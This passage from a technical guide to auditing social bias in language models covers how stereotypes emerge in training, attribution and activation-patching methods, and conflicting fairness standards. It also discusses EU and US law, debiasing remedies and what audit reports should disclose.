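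The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. But the data were clearly skewed. In images whose captions contained words about crime, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as in the collection as a whole, and people labelled Black appeared 51% more often. It is unknown whether the models learned these associations in proportion.

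### When a language model picks up its stereotypes

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested over 780 checkpoints on CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, where a score above 50% means a preference for stereotyped sentences.

In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, the scores rose most steeply in the first 6.8% of pre-training and then stayed fairly level through the rest of training, including post-training. More closely spaced early checkpoints suggest that much of the rise came even earlier. The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores before training and after 20,000 steps, about 1% of pre-training.

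| Type of stereotype | Untrained model | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Social class and occupation | 47% | 71% |
| Gender | 57% | 63% |
| Race | 53% | 57% |
| Nationality | 38% | 51% |
| Religion | 21% | 41% |
| All pairs | 46% | 58% |

Some of an untrained model's scores are far from 50% even though it has learned no stereotypes, probably because the two sentences in a pair can differ in length and wording. The usual reading of CrowS-Pairs, which treats distance from 50% as bias, would therefore be misleading here. Training raised the religion score by 20 points, but the resulting 41% would usually be read as a preference for the opposite of the stereotype. For gender, less than half of the distance from 50% came from training.

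To test whether the model learned these preferences from the corpus, Yahia and colleagues looked at the words that differ within each pair. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second as full of diligent people. The researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information of "Italy" with each adjective in a sample of the corpus, counting words up to 40 apart as appearing together. They compared the difference between the two scores with the model's preference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

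Before training, the model's preferences were unrelated to the corpus's. From step 2,000 onwards, the model consistently tended to prefer the version that the corpus favoured, and the same happened in Pythia 1B, another open model trained on a different corpus. The model must therefore have acquired this tendency during training, while it was rapidly improving at predicting ordinary text. This fits the view that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns that "dog" goes with "bark".

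### Changing the random seed or the data

Two models trained on the same text can differ because their starting values and the order of the training documents are random. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters that differed only in the random seed. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores fell within 3.9 percentage points of one another, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.4 points. The researchers conclude that a stable average can hide large changes in individual categories.

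However, the physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, so one pair moves the score by 1.4 points. If ten models each had a 60% chance of preferring the stereotype in every pair, independently of one another, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 18 points on 72 pairs and 3.7 points on the full set of 1,677. Both figures are close to what the researchers found, so the large gap for physical appearance is not evidence that the seed affects this bias more than others.

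They also compared 25 one-billion-parameter models trained the same way on different selections of text. No selection consistently reduced bias. Removing Reddit, for example, brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, produced no clear trend in StereoSet scores.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mix | StereoSet score |
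|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 61.9% |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, since StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds alone. Nearly all the recipes also consist mainly of English web text, and if a stereotype is common across the web, removing one website will leave plenty of other examples. The experiment therefore shows that choosing among ordinary web mixtures is an unreliable way to reduce bias, but not that the data are unimportant.

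Corpora that differ more can have clearer effects. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models from scratch, one for each combination of three model designs and three 89-billion-token corpora. The models then completed Wikipedia sentences about people from various groups, given only the opening words. Models trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, tended to write more positively than Wikipedia about every ethnic group, while models trained on medical literature were generally more neutral. The size of the effect varied between designs. These are mostly differences in tone, though, and a model can become more positive about every group without narrowing the gap between them.

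### Where the model and the corpus disagree

If models copied their data, the racial group that appears most often with a disease in the corpus would also appear most often with it in the output. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, checked this for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They counted words for racial groups near mentions of each disease, then compared each group's share of those words with its share of real American patients and of patients that GPT-4 had invented for an earlier study.

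Black people accounted for 46% of the racial mentions near these diseases, though they make up about 12% of the American population. Some of these mentions may refer to the colour black, and writers often don't state a patient's race when the patient is white. GPT-4 exaggerated many of the skews. For example, the corpus somewhat over-represented Black people in text about hypertension, and GPT-4 over-represented them far more. This could happen without any extra prejudice in the model, because a model asked to invent a typical patient may choose the most likely group almost every time, even if that group is only modestly more likely than the others.

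Tuberculosis is harder to explain in this way. Hispanic people appeared near mentions of the disease in the corpus less often than their share of real cases would suggest, but GPT-4 over-represented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the model may connect the two indirectly, for instance through poverty. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been trained on different text. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and RedPajama follows the recipe for another company's model.

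Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, could compare a model with the text it had learned from. ClinicalBERT is a small model from 2019 trained on notes from a Boston hospital. It fills in missing words, so Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and gender, and recorded the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused". Of 32 statistically significant differences between white men and other groups, 21 (65.6%) were in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white ones, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

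The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that most of the bias came from the model rather than its data. If the model's differences had no relation to the notes, the 32 results would split at least as unevenly as 21 to 11 about 11% of the time. The paper also lists only 17 of these results individually. Some of the counts are very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which implies that the sample contained only about 2,100 tokens of notes on them. "Agitated" never appears in those notes, but at the rate for white patients it would be expected only about once.

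The comparison also has a more basic problem, which is that Soetan used the hospital's records to work out each patient's race, but ClinicalBERT learned from the notes, not those records. If a note did not mention that a patient was Black, the model could not have connected the patient's race with the word "refused". The model's output about "a Black patient" may instead depend on the few notes that mention race, or on the general text it learned from before the hospital notes.

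*Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a study of speech translation, gives some further evidence that models don't simply copy their training data. It found that the data were mostly masculine, but that none of the models closely followed each term's most frequent gender in the data.

 
*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) therefore rejects the assumption that gender bias in speech translation simply reflects the training data.

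### Linking an output to particular documents

Counts describe a corpus as a whole, but an auditor may also want to know which documents led to a particular answer. The simplest method is text matching with a tool such as OLMoTrace, which can show where the model's exact words appear in the training data. A match does not show that the model learned the phrase from that document, and the tool misses stereotypes that the model expresses in new words. Text matching also cannot trace a tendency to approve fewer loans for one group, because there is no phrase to search for.

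Influence functions try to answer a causal question, namely how an output would change if the developers removed one document and trained the model again. Retraining once per document is impossible, so the method estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of document z on output q = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the document's gradient, the direction in which it changes the model's parameters, and g(q) is the gradient for the output. If they point in similar directions, training on the document makes the output more likely. H measures how sharply the model's average error changes as its parameters move, and H⁻¹ corrects for some movements affecting that error more than others. For a model with a billion parameters, H would contain a billion billion numbers, so every practical version of the method uses an approximation.

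The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the method finds the right documents.

1. They chose something a model could learn, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and removed every sentence containing it from a corpus.
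2. They trained one small model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one, and checked that only the first had learned it.
3. They used influence functions on the first model to see whether the highest-scoring sentences were the ones they had removed for the second.

On average, high-scoring sentences were relevant but did not always contain the rule or fact itself. Results varied with the subject, the size of the model and the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

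The method subtracts a document's influence on one sentence from its influence on a nearly identical sentence that has the feature being studied, and this step could be useful for group bias. An auditor could use a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The influence of documents about nursing in general would then largely cancel out, and documents that connect nursing with women would stand out. But a stereotype may come from millions of documents that each have almost no influence, so removing any one of them would have no measurable effect.

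Checking the results is also expensive. *[Where's the Indirect Evidence?]* 

is a 2026 study of grammar in which retraining models to confirm the attributions took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

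Changing the data and retraining the model gives the clearest evidence that the data caused a bias. Biderman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Pythia, whose developers had published the checkpoints and the order of the training text. They went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping, so text used late in pre-training can still alter a bias learned early. But the swap made feminine pronouns more common overall and also changed which jobs they appeared with, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

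### Following a stereotype through the network

Activation patching is a method for finding where in a model a preference arises. Yahia and colleagues used it to find out whether post-training changes how a model produces stereotypes.

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences. A program saves each layer's activations at every token and records how strongly the model prefers "lazy" to "diligent".
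2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", so the model has trouble telling which country the sentence is about. The preference usually shrinks.
3. In the patched run, the program keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one token in one layer. If the preference returns, that activation carries information that the preference depends on.

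The share of the preference that returns is

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the preference is 0.5 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.4 after restoring one activation, then restoring that activation recovers 0.3 of the 0.4 lost, or 75%. Repeating this for every layer maps where the preference arises.

The maps for base models and their post-trained versions were very similar in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring activations from the base model in the post-trained model, or the other way round, worked about as well as restoring the model's own. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

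This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanism behind the bias in place in these models. But activations for many other kinds of knowledge might be interchangeable too, because post-training starts from the base model and adjusts it.

### Whether post-training removes bias

OpenAI's results seem to contradict this. In their study of user names, Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed sentences, while OpenAI compared replies to users. A model could keep a stereotype but learn not to express it when someone asks for help.

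Several studies support that distinction. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, by Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, bases the conclusion in its title on both outputs and internal representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that internally associated an ambiguous picture of a florist or nurse with women but often called the person a man when forced to choose, so suppressing the association did not make the answer fairer.

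If the choice of measure explained everything, though, studies of generated text should all find less bias after post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) provide a test in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. Another model then identified each character's gender.

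| Version | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example conversations | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

Odds are the number of women per man. Tripling them would raise women's share of the characters in a job from 50% to 75%, but from 10% to only 25%. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male. Post-training therefore made women more common without removing the stereotypes about which jobs they do, much as in the older OLMo models. The intervals overlap, so the increase after the first stage could be due to chance.

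The post-training data do not explain the shift. In the example conversations, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Copying those mentions would have produced more male characters. However, the researchers used a different prompt for the base model, which could account for some of the first increase.

Gadhia and colleagues also found an effect that can't be seen by counting male and female characters. When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied in content, but the increase for stories about women was small after the first stage and undetectable after the later ones.

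So the difference between sentence probabilities and replies explains only part of the disagreement. The studies also examined different biases. OpenAI tested whether a user's name changed the reply to the same request, while Gadhia and colleagues tested which gender a model gives to a fictional mechanic. A developer can train a model to ignore the user's name without changing the gender it gives to the mechanic.

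Better answers also vary less with the user's name. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what 44:4 is. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini gave Melissa a wrong answer about adults and infants, and Anthony a wrong answer about chromosomes. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Some of OpenAI's reduction may come from the model becoming more competent and consistent, which would not affect its preference between two fixed sentences.

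The training also differed. Olmo 3's last stage rewarded answers that a program could check, which does little to discourage stereotypes. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded replies that met broader criteria. Even training meant to improve behaviour can fail for groups that developers overlook. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) reports that post-trained models can amplify their base models' bias against transgender and non-binary people, which popular benchmarks miss because they mostly compare men with women. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) finds that post-training can increase implicit racial bias by making a model less likely to recognise that a text concerns race.

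To settle the dispute, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same groups at every stage of one model's training. Yahia and colleagues tried to add the BBQ benchmark, which tests a model's answers, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 also tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question, even after post-training. This can make a model look less biased than it is.

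## Deciding whether a gap matters and what to change

After measuring a gap, and perhaps tracing it to its source, an auditor still has to decide whether anyone should act on it. Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap determines how many people it affects. Whether the gap is unfair depends on a standard that can't be derived from the data.

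### What a 3.7-point gap means

Arcuschin and colleagues measured a statistically significant 3.7-point gap in loan approvals between applicants of different religions. Suppose the model approved 50% of the favoured group and 46.3% of the other. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher would be 0.93. In hiring, US employers have long checked such ratios against the four-fifths rule, from the federal government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A hiring tool with these rates would pass easily, but in lending the gap would mean 37,000 fewer approvals for every million applicants in the less favoured group.

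The same gap can pass or fail depending on how many people the model approves overall.

| Approval rates | Ratio of approvals | Four-fifths rule | Ratio of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6.3% | 0.63 | Fails | 1.04 |
| 50% and 46.3% | 0.93 | Passes | 1.07 |
| 95% and 91.3% | 0.96 | Passes | 1.74 |

The ratio of approvals looks best in the case with the highest approval rates, but in that case the less favoured applicants are 74% more likely to be rejected. Small gaps also compound. If applicants go through three rounds of screening, each with a ratio of 0.926, the overall ratio is 0.926³, or 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule.

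The ratio also doesn't account for chance. If a model approves five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.8. Under the guidelines, agencies could discount a large difference based on very few people, and could act on a smaller one if it was both statistically and practically significant.

### Three standards that conflict

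Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and knows only whether each person's credit record is strong or weak. In both groups, 80% of people with strong records and 20% of those with weak records would repay a loan. Group A has 50 people with strong records and group B has 25, so 50 people in A and 35 in B would repay.

Equal treatment of matched cases means two applicants with the same record get the same decision. Equal outcomes means the lender approves the same share of each group. Equal accuracy means the lender makes mistakes equally often for both groups. For example, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. The lender in this example always approves applicants with strong records. To meet the last two standards, it also has to approve some applicants from group B with weak records, chosen at random.

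| Standard the lender follows | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B | Weak records approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50 | 25 | 80% | 57% | 0 of 75 |
| Equal outcomes | 50 | 50 | 80% | 71% | 25 of 75 |
| Equal accuracy | 50 | 65 | 80% | 80% | 40 of 75 |

Each policy violates the other two standards. Better information would reduce the conflict but not end it. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would approve 50 people in A and 35 in B, which would satisfy equal treatment and equal accuracy but not equal outcomes.

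Different measures of accuracy can also conflict. Under equal treatment, 80% of the approved borrowers in each group repay, so an approval means the same thing for both. But the lender turns away 20% of the good borrowers in A and 43% of those in B. The two are linked by

FPR / (1 − FNR) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v],

where p is the share of the group that would repay, v is the share of approved borrowers who repay, FPR is the share of bad borrowers the lender approves, and FNR is the share of good borrowers it refuses. With v at 80% for both groups, the right-hand side is 0.25 for A and 0.13 for B. At least one of the error rates therefore has to differ.

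The argument for equal treatment is that nobody should lose a loan because of a name. Equal treatment is also the easiest standard to test, because an auditor can compare matched pairs without knowing who would have repaid. But it takes each person's record as given, even though that record may reflect earlier discrimination. An auditor who swaps only names will also miss other cues, such as the adjectives in a résumé.

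A test of equal outcomes would detect both problems, but it would also count every difference between groups as bias, even a relevant one. To pass, a model would have to mention cervical screening as often to men as to women.

Equal accuracy suits services such as speech recognition and medical triage, where mistakes cause the harm. However, checking for it requires reliable information about the right answer. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approved them, and an employer's performance ratings may also be biased.

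For hiring and lending, equal treatment is a sensible minimum, because a name or religion is not a legitimate reason for a different decision. Equal treatment doesn't show that the criteria are fair, so the auditor should also compare outcomes and, where possible, errors. In medicine, a patient's sex can be relevant, so equal accuracy is usually the better starting point.

Fiction has no correct outcome, so an auditor has to choose a reference point. Görge and colleagues score a corpus by how far its groups are from equal shares, but they note that the score could use population figures instead. A corpus in which 10% of mechanics are women would score badly against equal shares but might score well against population figures.

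### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on bias apply to "high-risk" uses, which include employment, education and access to essential services. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's safety or fundamental rights, and must take steps to correct them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

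The amendment also makes audits easier by adding Article 4a, which lets developers and users of any AI system or model process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Among other conditions, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate, and nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties. That last condition could make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

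The duty to publish a summary of training data applies to general-purpose models themselves. It is in a different chapter of the AI Act from the high-risk rules, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that only the high-risk chapter is delayed. A developer whose model becomes part of someone else's high-risk system will also have to agree in writing what information and technical access to provide. Releasing a general-purpose model under an open licence does not remove this duty.

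New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish each group's selection rate and the ratio of that rate to the highest group's rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and leaves out age, although older applicants faced the most consistent penalty in the hiring studies.

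US federal law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, a neutral practice disadvantaging a group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits both. But federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules, and in June 2026 the Transportation Department announced it was dropping its own.

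The four-fifths rule is losing its official status too. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines conflict with Title VII, and the federal personnel office removed them from its regulations on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent its own proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

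Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's two prohibitions as compatible, and that the department relied on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In any case, agencies cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. States also have their own rules. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

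The EEOC now prioritizes disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. That could make small gaps matter more legally. A 3-point preference for Black or female applicants would usually pass the four-fifths rule, but a decision that changes with the applicant's name looks a lot like disparate treatment. It is unclear how a court would apply intent to a language model.

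| Rule | Does it apply to a general-purpose model itself? |
|---|---|
| EU summary of training data | Yes |
| EU duty to check data for bias | No, only to systems for high-risk uses |
| New York City's hiring audit | No, only to the use of a hiring tool |
| Title VII | No, only to employment practices |

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to remove hostile text about a group. Udagawa and colleagues deleted sentences from a sample of Common Crawl until no more than 1% of the remaining sentences about any group showed negative regard. "Terrorist" then appeared in sentences about Arab people at 46% of its previous rate, and "supremacist" in those about white people at 19%. Positive associations stayed about the same or rose slightly. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

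This method can also remove a lot of legitimate text. Before any deletions, more than 20% of sentences about white people showed negative regard, so reducing that share to 1% meant deleting about a fifth of all sentences about them. One sentence eligible for deletion was a news report of a racist assault. A model trained on the remaining text might learn less about discrimination.

Görge and colleagues tested models trained on a corrected corpus. They removed strongly worded stereotypes and changed some male words to female ones, because the text contained about 592,000 male and 235,000 female words. A simple version swapped words from a list, and a more careful version had a language model check whether the new sentence was grammatical and made sense. A human checker accepted 40% of the simple version's decisions and 77% of the careful version's.

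Görge and colleagues then trained three small models further on the altered text. They also trained a copy on unaltered text, because comparing a corrected model only with the original, as most earlier studies had done, can't show whether the corrections helped or whether any extra training would have done the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, this copy scored better than either corrected version on two standard tests, RedditBias and BBQ.

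The corrections did change the model's results on a test of sentences about jobs. The table gives the female share of gendered words in the model's answers, calculated from the published imbalance scores, and the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Female share, stereotypically male jobs | Female share, stereotypically female jobs | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
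| Original | 21% | 71% | 60.0% |
| Trained on unaltered text | 20% | 60% | 53.6% |
| Trained with simple swaps | 64% | 85% | 54.0% |
| Trained with careful swaps | 47% | 74% | 54.6% |

The careful swaps almost balanced the male jobs, but both methods left the female jobs more female than training on unaltered text did. This overcorrection probably happened because the swaps added women in male jobs without adding men in female ones. The loss of accuracy came from the extra training, since training on unaltered text lowered it at least as much.

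Swapping works much less well for religion, because a sentence that mentions a religion is usually about it. The human checker accepted only 6% of the simple version's decisions. The careful version changed so few sentences that the imbalance fell by just 7%. The stereotype filter marked 1,705 of the 21,912 sentences about religion for removal. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has a high false positive rate, so the corpus probably lost some harmless text about religions it already seldom mentioned.

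The extra training used only 18.7 million tokens, about one for every 800,000 in the Llama 3 models' earlier training data, so it may have been too little to undo what the model had learned.

### Changing the corpus before pre-training

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, avoided that problem by training models from scratch on about 100 million words. Each run took about 30 hours of graphics-card time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a model from 2018. They measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and language ability with tests of grammar and basic knowledge.

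| Change to the corpus | Bias score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence | Clearly lower | Lower at first, then almost normal |
| Add copies of random sentences instead | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
| Remove toxic sentences | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Remove as many non-toxic sentences instead | Less reduction | Similar loss |
| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
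| Randomly change the race or gender of people in the text | Lower than with gender swaps | Slightly higher |

The two comparisons with random sentences are the most valuable part of the experiment because they help rule out that the remedy only seemed to reduce bias by making the model worse. This could happen because models with better language ability tend to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models of this type. The random changes caused similar losses of ability but reduced bias less, so the content of the changes must have mattered.

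These results are more encouraging than those from the 25 data recipes, which mixed ordinary web sources and did not edit the text about particular groups. But the models were tiny and could only fill in missing words, and the stereotype benchmarks used to score them only weakly predict how a chatbot treats people. Trhlik and colleagues recommend their method for finding promising remedies, which developers would then have to test on larger models.

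Removing toxic text may also harm the people it is meant to protect. The C4 word list removed a far larger share of documents in African American English than in White-aligned English. Görge and colleagues cite a study of 1.5-billion-parameter models in which filtering out toxic text reduced toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity.

### Changing the model or the prompt

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt and four kinds of training on seven models. One test used BBQ's unanswerable questions about two people, and the other used five-turn conversations. The score is the share of answers that do not follow a stereotype, so higher is better. The last column shows the change in accuracy on a reading test, which was measured only for the training methods.

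| Remedy for Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ | Conversations | Reading test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 76.8% | – |
| Warn the model about bias | 52.6% | 89.2% | – |
| Have it review its answer | 82.7% | 83.0% | – |
| Have it rewrite the prompt first | 95.5% | 78.8% | – |
| Have it reason step by step to avoid bias | 82.8% | 94.4% | – |
| Train it on answers that reverse stereotypes | 52.1% | 82.1% | 0.0 |
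| Train it to prefer those answers to stereotyped ones | 58.6% | 82.5% | +0.3 |
| Subtract a "bias vector" | 82.8% | 80.6% | −22.6 |
| Reward helpful and harmless answers | 46.1% | 88.7% | −2.0 |

To calculate the bias vector, the researchers trained a copy of the model to give biased answers and recorded how its parameters changed. They then moved the original model's parameters by the same amount in the opposite direction:

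new parameters = original − (biased copy − original).

This worked well on BBQ but damaged abilities unrelated to bias. All four models tested for such damage lost at least 11 points on the reading test.

Prompts generally did better than training, and they leave the model unchanged. However, having the model rewrite the prompt was much less effective in long conversations, where the rewrite sometimes changed what the user had asked. Prompts also failed to remove the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring test, but editing the model's activations nearly closed them. For a gap in decisions, the hiring test result is stronger evidence than a score on BBQ.

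The scoring also hides overcorrection. On BBQ, Xu and colleagues count an answer as unbiased if the model either declines to choose or chooses against the stereotype. A model that always chose against the stereotype would score 100%, though it would be just as unfair to the other group. Choosing between the two groups by coin toss would score about 50%, close to Llama's score with no remedy. Developers who use this score should report the two kinds of acceptable answer separately.

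The auditor should test a remedy on the matched pairs that revealed the gap and on new ones, and should also check groups and tasks that the remedy did not target. If a lender's model does not need names, removing them from the input is simpler than retraining the model, though other cues such as dialect will remain.

### What an audit report should disclose

Other people can check an audit only if the report contains enough detail to repeat it and to recalculate the result.

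| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, test dates, full prompts and settings | Company details in a prompt can turn a 2-point gap into an 11-point one |
| Every name or other cue, and how many applications carried it | Thousands of pairs may rest on five names |
| Every test, including those that found nothing | Among 100 tests of an unbiased model, about five will look significant |
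| Each group's rate, the gap, its direction and its margin of error | A ratio or a p-value alone hides how many people the gap affects |
| The smallest gap the audit could have detected | Otherwise a small audit can pass for proof of fairness |
| Refusals and invalid answers, by group | A model can look unbiased because it seldom answers |
| Any auditor model, its error rates for each group, and who supplied the human labels | Unequal error rates can create a gap or reverse one |
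| The fairness standard and the reason for choosing it | Readers may accept the measurement but reject the standard |
| Side effects of any remedy, and who paid for the audit | A lower bias score may come from a less capable model |

The auditor should also publish the code and the model's raw answers, unless they contain private data. If the test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, an independent reviewer could examine them.

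A new audit is necessary whenever the developer changes the model, or the company using it changes the prompt, the task or the kind of people it serves. An online model can change without a new name, so a company that relies on one should also repeat the audit on a fixed schedule. New York's yearly interval is a reasonable maximum for hiring, but a model that changes every few months needs more frequent audits.

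Repeat audits also have to be large enough to detect a change. In the loan example, the margin of error was about 1.5 points. If a second audit of the same size uses new applications, the margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 2.1 points, so a remedy that cut the gap from 3.7 points to 2 could easily appear to have done nothing. Using the same applications both times would usually make the comparison more precise. Adding some new ones would show whether the improvement extends to cases the developer hasn't seen.
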